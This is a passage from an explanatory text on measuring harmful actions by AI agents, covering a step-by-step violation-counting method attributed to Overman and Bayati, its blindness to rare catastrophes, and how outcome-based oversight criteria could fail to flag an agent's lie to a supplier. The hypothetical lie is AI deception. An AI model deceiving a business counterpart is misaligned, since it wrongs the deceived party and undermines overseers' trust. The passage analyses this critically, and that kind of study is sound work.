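The method doesn't count a violation if every available action is at least as harmful. But it judges one step at a time, so it counts a harm that the agent could avoid now but needs for a better result later. Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A long-run rate gives little protection if a single action can do more damage than all the others combined, so such actions need a separate check before the agent takes them.

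All three criteria can miss what is wrong with the lie to the supplier. The agent can't undo the lie, but the forecast may be accurate and the financial loss small, so an overseer who relied on forecast accuracy and the size of the loss would allow it. A rule against lying, enforced by a penalty like those in RLVP, would discourage the lie however good the price.
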